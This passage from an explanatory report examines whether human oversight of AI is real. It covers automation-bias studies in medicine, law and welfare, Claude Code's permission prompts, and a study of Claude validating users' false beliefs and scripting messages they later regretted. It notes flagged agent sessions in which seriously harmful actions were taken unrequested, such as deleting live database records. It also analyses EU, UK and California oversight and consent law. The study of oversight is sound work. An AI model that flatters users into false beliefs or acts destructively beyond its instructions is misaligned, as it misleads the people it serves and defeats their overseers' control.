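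In the MRI study, the 71% agreement rate is not much evidence that radiologists deferred to the AI. Radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time, so they would agree on about 67% of yes/no questions even if neither knew the other's answer. The radiologists changed their answers in only about 6% of cases, and their main mistake was to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right.

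These clinicians look far more independent than Dratsch's radiologists, possibly because they had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which doctors in practice may not do. Their AI also didn't start with a run of correct answers that might have built their trust. But the studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether either factor explains the difference.

The overall figures mostly reflect the endoscopy study, which supplied 12,000 of the decisions. Three of the four studies used a simulated AI, and the fourth, on X-rays, used a real model but only 12 images. All four used online questionnaires about past cases, so they measured professionals' judgment but not their behavior when a patient is waiting.

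A randomised trial in real consultations, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot called PreA. Software trained to distinguish notes written by doctors with PreA's help from notes written without it did little better than guessing. The two groups also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

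The trial report calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. It is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, which would probably have left a recognisable style. Occasional over-reliance is harder to rule out, because accepting one wrong suggestion in 50 would hardly change the overall pattern. Doctors could also have adopted suggestions that matched what they would have written anyway.

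### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Relying on an AI might also change how well people work without it. Late in 2021, four Polish centres began using a tool that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

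The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the highlights search less actively when there are none. If they are right, the usual measures of reliance would miss the effect, because these examinations had no AI output to accept or reject.

Critics have pointed to other explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, including those that used it, so doctors may have found less because they were busier. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, and three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

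The study shows that detection fell after the tool was introduced, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the drop. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for several months, then compare the two groups' detection rates when neither is using it.

### Invented citations that courts caught

*Mata v Avianca* was an early example of a problem that courts now see regularly. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most concern false citations. The database had more than 500 cases by November 2025, and courts have found more since. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total does not show how many lawyers were careless.

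Each case is strong evidence about one filing, since a judge has looked at it. But nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so the database can't show what share of them contain false citations. Five hundred filings with false citations would be 1% of 50,000 filings, or 0.01% of five million. The database also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those a party corrected before the court had to mention them. A rising total could mean that more people are filing unchecked work, that more people are using AI, or that judges and opponents have started checking.

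Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to label 1,339 AI incident reports. These reports also lack a total for comparison, and each label is less certain than a court's finding.

### Clerks who rarely changed the computer's result

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions. A computer then assigned the profile, which determined what help the person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Explanations for the low figure included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

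Those explanations involve different problems. A clerk with no time may not notice an error, one who fears her supervisor may notice it but not correct it, and one who thinks the computer is objective may not check for one. The override rate would be the same in all three cases.

The override rate doesn't show how many profiles were wrong, because nobody had a set of correct ones for comparison, but it does limit the share of errors that clerks could have corrected. If one profile in ten was wrong, they corrected at most 6% of the errors, even if every change was an improvement. If only one in 200 was wrong, they could have corrected them all. A clerk could also have changed a profile without an override by recording an answer differently, which would have left no sign of disagreement.

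The typical judge in Kentucky, by contrast, overrode the recommendation to release defendants without money bail more often than she followed it. Knowing that people are allowed to override a recommendation is therefore little help in predicting how often they will.

### Approving commands in a coding tool

Coding assistants that act on their own create many more decisions of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can run commands on a programmer's computer, and in its manual mode it asks for permission first. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

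A figure of 97% sounds like habit, but it can't show that by itself. Suppose four programmers each see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30 of them:

| Programmer | Prompts that deserved refusal | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who reads everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B, who refuses at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | about 29 |
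| C, who is careful and fussy | 1 | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| D, who notices only some dangers | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

All four programmers approve 97% of requests. A and C approve no dangerous commands, while B and D approve most of the ones they see. To tell them apart, we need to know how many requests deserved refusal and which ones each programmer refused.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Perfectly careful users would have produced the same change if the tool had improved so that 3% of its requests deserved refusal instead of 7%.

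The approval rate also leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules allowing some commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. People who had stopped reading prompts may have been the most likely to turn them off, in which case the approval rate would no longer include them.

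Anthropic contrasts the 3% of commands that users refuse with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that they reject, which shows that users do push back on some things. The difference is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because a plan is a proposal about what to build, and users may have good reason to want a different plan far more often than they have reason to block a command.

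### A planted command

Anthropic had better evidence from an experiment with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

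Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

Every planted command should have been refused, so this result measures how often people approve commands they shouldn't, which the approval rate can't do. It also makes the 3% refusal rate less convincing as evidence of careful review. If ordinary users caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands and never refused a harmless one, about 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate, which is implausible for routine coding. If ordinary users resemble the testers, most of their refusals probably have other causes, such as wanting the task done differently.

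The decline over long sessions also fits approval fatigue, but the evidence is weaker. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Someone who reached 50 prompts before the planted one may have been a faster, less careful worker from the start. Testers in long sessions may also have come to expect safe prompts because every earlier one had been safe.

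The testers had less to lose than programmers who could wreck their own files, so they may have been more careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic's post doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so some of the 143 may have been refusing indiscriminately.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome because a tool that interrupts people less can do more work for them. It published the experiment to explain why it was replacing prompts as the default. An independent group should repeat the test with programmers working on their own code. The effect is large enough that the choice of testers probably doesn't explain all of it, but the percentage may not carry over to other tools or kinds of danger.

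In the same post, Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, a model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Because the sample contained only flagged sessions, this is not the rate for ordinary ones. It does suggest that manual approval fails to stop some serious mistakes in real use.

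### Three ways a conversation can mislead

Unlike users who see a permission prompt, people who talk to a chatbot about their lives may accept its view of a situation without noticing that they had a choice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

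They measured three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- **Reality distortion.** The AI leads her to believe something false, such as that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgement distortion.** She knows the facts but adopts a view that isn't really hers, for example that economic needs should come before the environment.
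- **Action distortion.** She knows the facts and what she values, but has the AI write her public comment, and the comment doesn't express her position.

The first is close to uninformed acceptance. The third can occur even if the AI's text is accurate and well written, because the text doesn't represent her. None of the reliance measures in the standard experiments would detect this.

Researchers usually can't see a person's values in a chat, or what she did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for distortion, meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness. That control creates the potential for harm even when the doctor is good and does none.

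The researchers counted harm as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it. For example, a user might say that she had sent the AI's message and regretted it, or describe something she had done because of a false belief. The table combines their results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
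| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

Signs of actual harm appeared in about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and in about 2% of those with the same potential for action distortion. Both figures are probably underestimates, because users who regret sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and those who still believe a false story have no reason to express regret.

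Although the rates are low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In the severe cases, users usually took an active role. They asked Claude to confirm their suspicions, say whether a partner was manipulative, or write the exact words to send. Claude distorted reality most often by agreeing with what users already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. In some conversations, users returned dozens of times for the next message to a romantic interest and sent it with little or no change. Some users who had sent such messages wrote things like "it wasn't me".

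Someone who has trouble putting things into words may ask for a script and get a message that says what she means better than she could have said it. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not inherently a problem, and that losing a skill matters only if a person needs it to see her situation accurately or act on her values. But a rater who sees only the request and the script can't tell whether the message expressed what the sender meant, so it makes sense to read the potential rates as a measure of risk.

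### Users' approval

Users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues assessed more than 500,000 conversations that had this feedback. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. A company that judged its chatbot by these ratings would be inclined to see such conversations as successes.

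Users who showed signs of having acted against their values or judgement gave below-average ratings. This is partly a result of how the measure was defined, since regret counted as one of the signs. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. People have difficulty reporting this kind of harm because anyone who recognised the belief as false would probably have dropped it.

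The ratings don't prove that people prefer to hand over their judgement. Users rated the conversation as a whole, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who choose to leave feedback may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would strengthen the tendency to take over the user's judgement. They used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It chose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to provoke problematic behaviour. The replies it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked without it. So this reward model did not amplify the tendency, although the thumbs-up data might lead one to expect that. Training with it would not remove the tendency either.

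In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. New models, more trusting users or a change in who leaves feedback could each have contributed, but their effects can't be separated using this data.

### When one model grades another's conversations

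Two Claude models, rather than people, assessed the 1.5 million conversations. The first screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and the second, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones on a test set and found that more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe would still meet it.

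Small error rates matter a great deal when the event being counted is rare. A rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion means about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the model wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The real error rate could be much lower, but a test on a small set of conversations could easily miss one of this size. Other errors lower the count, since the screening step dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

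The ratings for treating the AI as an authority were meant to find users who submitted to Claude, but they also mistakenly picked up users who made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. It also covers only one company's chatbot and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't follow someone who becomes more dependent over months.

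A later project gives a more reassuring picture of ordinary use. Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. However, they varied in how well they understood the output, and people can edit a text without checking it.

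The outside groups also relied on automated rating and never saw the Claude conversations. They tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on the Claude data.

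## When the law treats a human sign-off as a real decision

Suppose a loan officer approves 200 credit scores a day. For each application, her screen shows a score and a recommendation to lend or refuse, and she clicks to confirm the recommendation. The bank has trained her to interpret the scores and lets her override any of them. But in a seven-hour day she has about two minutes per application, and reading a full file takes eight, so she rarely opens one.

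Applicants' rights can depend on whether the bank employee who signs off on a refusal has decided anything. The refusal is a human decision if she used the software to help her decide, but an automated one if she only passed on its score. EU law prohibits automated decisions with serious effects on a person unless an exception applies, while British and Californian law mostly allow them with safeguards.

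### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

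In guidance from 2018, EU data protection authorities required human oversight to be more than a token gesture. They rejected a literal reading of Article 22, under which one click by an employee would take a decision outside the article. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), then went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, whom the court calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was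 too low.

The judges wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the score worked. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the dispute was over whether a score could be a decision at all, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Whether the same score counts as a decision or only as information could therefore depend on how each bank uses it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

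Reliance on a score is hard to establish because officers can agree with the score without relying on it. If they refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants, they may be responding to unpaid debts in the files that also lowered the scores.

The Dutch data protection authority had a simpler case in August 2026, when it fined Uber €825 million. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber automatically suspended drivers who had low ratings or whom it suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which appears to describe the same case without naming the company, reports that no human assessment took place and that routinely approving a system's recommendations would probably not have been enough either.

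In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the original wording as still in force.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers and employers

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems and the way organisations use them. It does not define when a person has made a decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

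- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely from features such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. Separate verification matters because working in pairs did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight experiments.

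Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that built the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and affected people that they are using it.

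These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act. Deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

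Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act gives the main duty to the wrong party. The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls some of its causes, such as workload. In the loan officer's case, the software company could add a warning about over-reliance to its manual, and the bank could still give her 200 applications a day. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can be read as requiring deployers to address the bias too, although the article doesn't mention automation bias.

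They also warn that providers may treat giving notice as enough to meet the duty. Skitka's "Verify" prompts suggest that a notice alone would achieve little. Stronger warnings could make overseers reject too many correct outputs, and some of the harm would fall on applicants.

Some providers can avoid these duties by assessing for themselves that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks work that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on such tools too. The exemption would not help the loan officer's bank, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.

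### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling (using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from their data). A minister can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

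The changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). An organisation can now usually make significant decisions automatically if it tells the person about them and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

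The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* as draft guidance in March 2026, and the previous version stands until the ICO finalises the new one. The ICO had said that final guidance would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

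The ICO's position is clearest in the recruitment report it released with the draft. The report drew on evidence from more than 30 employers, many of whom did not realise they were making automated decisions. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that the ICO considers the AI to have made the decision if a manager sees only the candidates on an automated shortlist and lacks the time, information or authority to override it. Clicking "approve" without independent analysis is not enough to make the decision human. Chambers adds that the person must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect, so a later right of appeal does not make the original decision a human one.

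California's rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which adopted them in 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules recognise human involvement only if a person meets three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews and analyses it, together with any other information relevant to the decision.
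- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California's test therefore depends on what the reviewer does, while the AI Act mostly concerns what she is able to do. A reviewer who could read every file but never does might satisfy much of Article 14 of the Act, but she would fail California's test.

### Applying the tests to the loan officer

The tests overlap on competence, information and authority but differ on time.

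| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act | UK regulator's position | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | In guidance only | Understands the system and its output | Required | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | In guidance only | The system's limits and how to read its output | Required | Reviews the output and other relevant information |
| Authority | In guidance only | Can disregard or reverse the output | Required before the decision takes effect | Can make or change the decision |
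| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though "support" could cover it | Required | Not mentioned, though analysis takes time |

The loan officer has the competence and, at least on paper, the authority. The information is available to her, but she has no time to use it. Reading all 200 files would take almost 27 hours, and she could read only 52 a day even if she did nothing else.

In the EU, if the bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score is probably a decision under the SCHUFA judgment, whatever she does. The bank could meet its duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, because the CJEU looks at the whole lending process and not just at who is formally responsible. In the UK, her clicks would probably not count as meaningful involvement, so the bank would owe applicants the safeguards. In California, she would fail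 the second condition for every file she did not open. (Californian privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules may not apply to many bank loans.)

The bank could automate the 170 clearest applications and give her the other 30, with 14 minutes for each. She could then make real decisions on those 30. The bank would have to openly treat the 170 as automated decisions, which in the EU means finding an exception that covers them.

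That would probably serve applicants better than 200 clicks, but it could cause a different legal problem. Tech Times reports that the ICO considers it unfair to give some job candidates a human review and others none at the same stage. If the ICO took the same view of lending, the bank would need a good reason for choosing those 30.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

All these tests assume that a person with enough time, information and authority will catch the system's errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, challenges that assumption. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. His argument has six steps:

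1. Governments use algorithms that can be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for individual cases.
2. Policies permit these algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
3. This protects people only if the overseer can recognise bad outputs and replace them with better decisions.
4. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training solves the problem.
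5. The overseer's presence nevertheless reassures officials, courts and the public, and directs blame at frontline staff.
6. Oversight rules therefore make flawed systems look acceptable without making them safe.

Green illustrates the fifth step with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that can't change a sentence is pointless, and that if the score can change it, the court's concerns about accuracy and due process remain.

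Green's example of misplaced blame is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the technology bore more of the responsibility.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it. Agencies would test the oversight on laypeople and then on practitioners, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan.

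The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. People also resisted much of the wrong advice in the bird experiment and in the clinical studies by Campagner and colleagues. People can therefore oversee some systems under some conditions, and Green accepts that better design may help. But because success depends on the system and the conditions, nobody can assume that a particular arrangement works, which supports his demand for testing.

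Another reply is that weak oversight is better than none, but this may not hold if officials accept a worse system because they trust the reviewer to catch mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and a reviewer corrects ten of those refusals, leaving 40. If officials would have insisted on a system with only 20 wrongful refusals had there been no reviewer to trust, 20 more people are wrongly refused. Green's fifth step is a claim about what officials would otherwise have done. The claim is plausible, but he supports it with cases rather than measurements, so this evidence doesn't show how often it is true.

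Green's complaint that no policy defined "meaningful" oversight is now partly out of date. California lists conditions for such oversight and the ICO has explained what it expects, but neither requires proof that reviewers catch errors.

The same question now arises for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence about these agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO described human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging safeguard. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives reason to doubt that approval alone is enough.

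### Proving that someone over-relied

Laux and Ruschemeier ask how anyone could prove that automation bias had affected a decision. A court usually examines one case, but a single decision is rarely enough to show bias. An officer who wrongly refuses an applicant may have followed the score or misread the file. Re-creating her work as an experiment would be slow and expensive, and no standard test for automation bias exists. They conclude that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and check timestamps for signs of inattention.

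It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats it as a sign of unfairness if the selection rate for women is below 80% of the rate for men. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%. With numbers this small, selecting one more woman would bring the ratio to 100%. An overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair despite the 75% ratio, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's threshold.

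These difficulties are serious for anyone trying to prove what an overseer was thinking, but they matter less for the tests described above, which do not require proof of bias. In SCHUFA, the court relied on a pattern across many loans, and the ICO looks at whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to disagree. An applicant could show that the loan officer had two minutes to review a file that needed eight, without having to show why she clicked.

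### Evidence of a real decision

The bank's logs are the obvious evidence to check first. At 200 applications a day, they would contain about 26,000 decisions after six months. If the officer opened the file for only 3% of them, it would be hard to argue that she had analysed the rest. A record that she opened a file would be much weaker evidence of analysis, because she could have opened it without analysing it.

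The override rate is weaker evidence, as the Polish job centres showed. Green notes that some guidance would treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. But if 99% of 200 daily recommendations are right, an officer who makes no mistakes will override only two. A rule requiring her to override 5% would force her to reverse at least eight correct ones.

The bank could test whether the score determines the outcome by asking officers to record a decision on a random sample of applications before they see the score. Suppose they refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants in ordinary work but only 60% of similar applicants in the sample. The score then accounts for about 35 percentage points of the refusal rate. If they refuse 93% without seeing the score, they are mostly reaching the same conclusion from the file. This experiment would address the question of a "determining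 role" more directly than a count of refusals, though the CJEU did not ask for one.

Planted errors test whether the officer can use her authority to override a score. The bank could mix fictional applications in with real ones and give each a score that contradicts the file, such as one that counts a stranger's debt. If she confirms 54 out of 60 wrong scores, her sign-off offers little protection. The bank should also check that she accepts correct scores and that overriding a score doesn't count against her.

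Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but because of the cost, they doubt that lawmakers will require it. They propose that the AI Act's technical standards at least refer to current research on how people work with AI. The cost of testing is easier to justify for a bank with thousands of applicants than for a small employer that hires twice a year.

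Any such evidence has to be kept until someone needs it, which can take years. OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU gave its judgment in December 2023. Under the AI Act, a bank must keep its logs with the records that financial services law requires, but an employer that screens job applicants may be able to delete its logs after six months.

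## When the law treats consent to AI as informed and free

In the EU, a bank may decide on loans automatically if applicants explicitly consent. An applicant may tick the consent box without reading the form, or because she sees no other way to get a loan. Whether her tick counts as consent depends on what information she received, whether she could understand it, whether she was free to refuse, and whether she can withdraw her consent later. Courts and regulators examine what people were told and whether they were free to refuse much more closely than whether they could understand the information.

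Consenting to the use of AI is different from accepting its output. A patient may agree to let AI analyze her scan and still doubt the result.

### Consent under data protection law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines consent to the use of personal data as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, an organisation must be able to prove that the person consented. If the request for consent is part of a longer document, it must stand apart from the rest and be in plain language. The person can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, and the organisation must tell her this before she consents.

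The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says consent is not free if the person has no real choice or would suffer for refusing (*Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, 2020). In one example, a photo-editing app works only if users share their location, which the company also uses for advertising. Photo editing requires neither location data nor advertising, so the users' consent is invalid. The European Commission calls this "tied consent" and gives the example of an online film service that asks customers about their political beliefs. Customers may think they have to answer to see the films.

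An imbalance of power can also make consent invalid. VeraSafe's *Recital 43 Freely given consent* reproduces the GDPR's explanatory text on this point, which singles out public authorities. The EDPB takes a similar view of employers, and considers employees free to consent only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences. For example, an employer may ask staff to appear in a film if those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere. This is stricter than the philosophical tests of coercion described earlier, because even a mild penalty would make an employee's consent invalid.

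Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advises public authorities and employers to look to the others. A public hospital may therefore be able to analyse scans with AI without asking for consent under data protection law, in which case patients would have no consent to withdraw.

The rules on understanding are weaker. In a 2020 case about the phone company Orange Romania, the CJEU held that a company must show that it gave customers information from which they could easily understand the consequences of consenting. The test covers only the information, so the company doesn't have to check whether any particular customer understood it.

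### A refused phone contract

People may also have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, whether or not they consented to it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the CJEU calls CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information it gave her even suggested that her credit was good.

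The GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought this should include the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person affected understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if the system is complex.

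The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then point out that she had lived there for four. The main purpose of the explanation is to help people contest a decision in this way.

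CK could receive such an explanation and understand the score and its consequences, yet still not know how often the agency's scores are wrong. The GDPR provision requires information about the logic, significance and expected consequences of an automated decision, but does not mention error rates.

The judgment also limits when a company can withhold information as a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule denying people access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

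### Explanations and notices under the AI Act

CK's right to an explanation applies to decisions made solely by automated means. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that having a doctor make the final decision, which is meant to protect patients, may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

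The Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI recommendations, but it will help fewer of them than Ankolekar's description suggests. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare. Software that detects cancer on scans is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, which does not bring it under Article 86. The main rules for Annex III systems also don't start until December 2027, so the right may be of little use before then.

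Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. With some exceptions, organisations must also disclose deepfakes and tell people when AI is used to recognise their emotions. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, and the delays agreed later mostly concern high-risk systems.

A notice that someone is talking to an AI gives no information about how reliable the AI is. It may not reduce the AI's influence either. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a reply changed participants' judgement just as much when they believed it came from an AI.

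### The ban on manipulation

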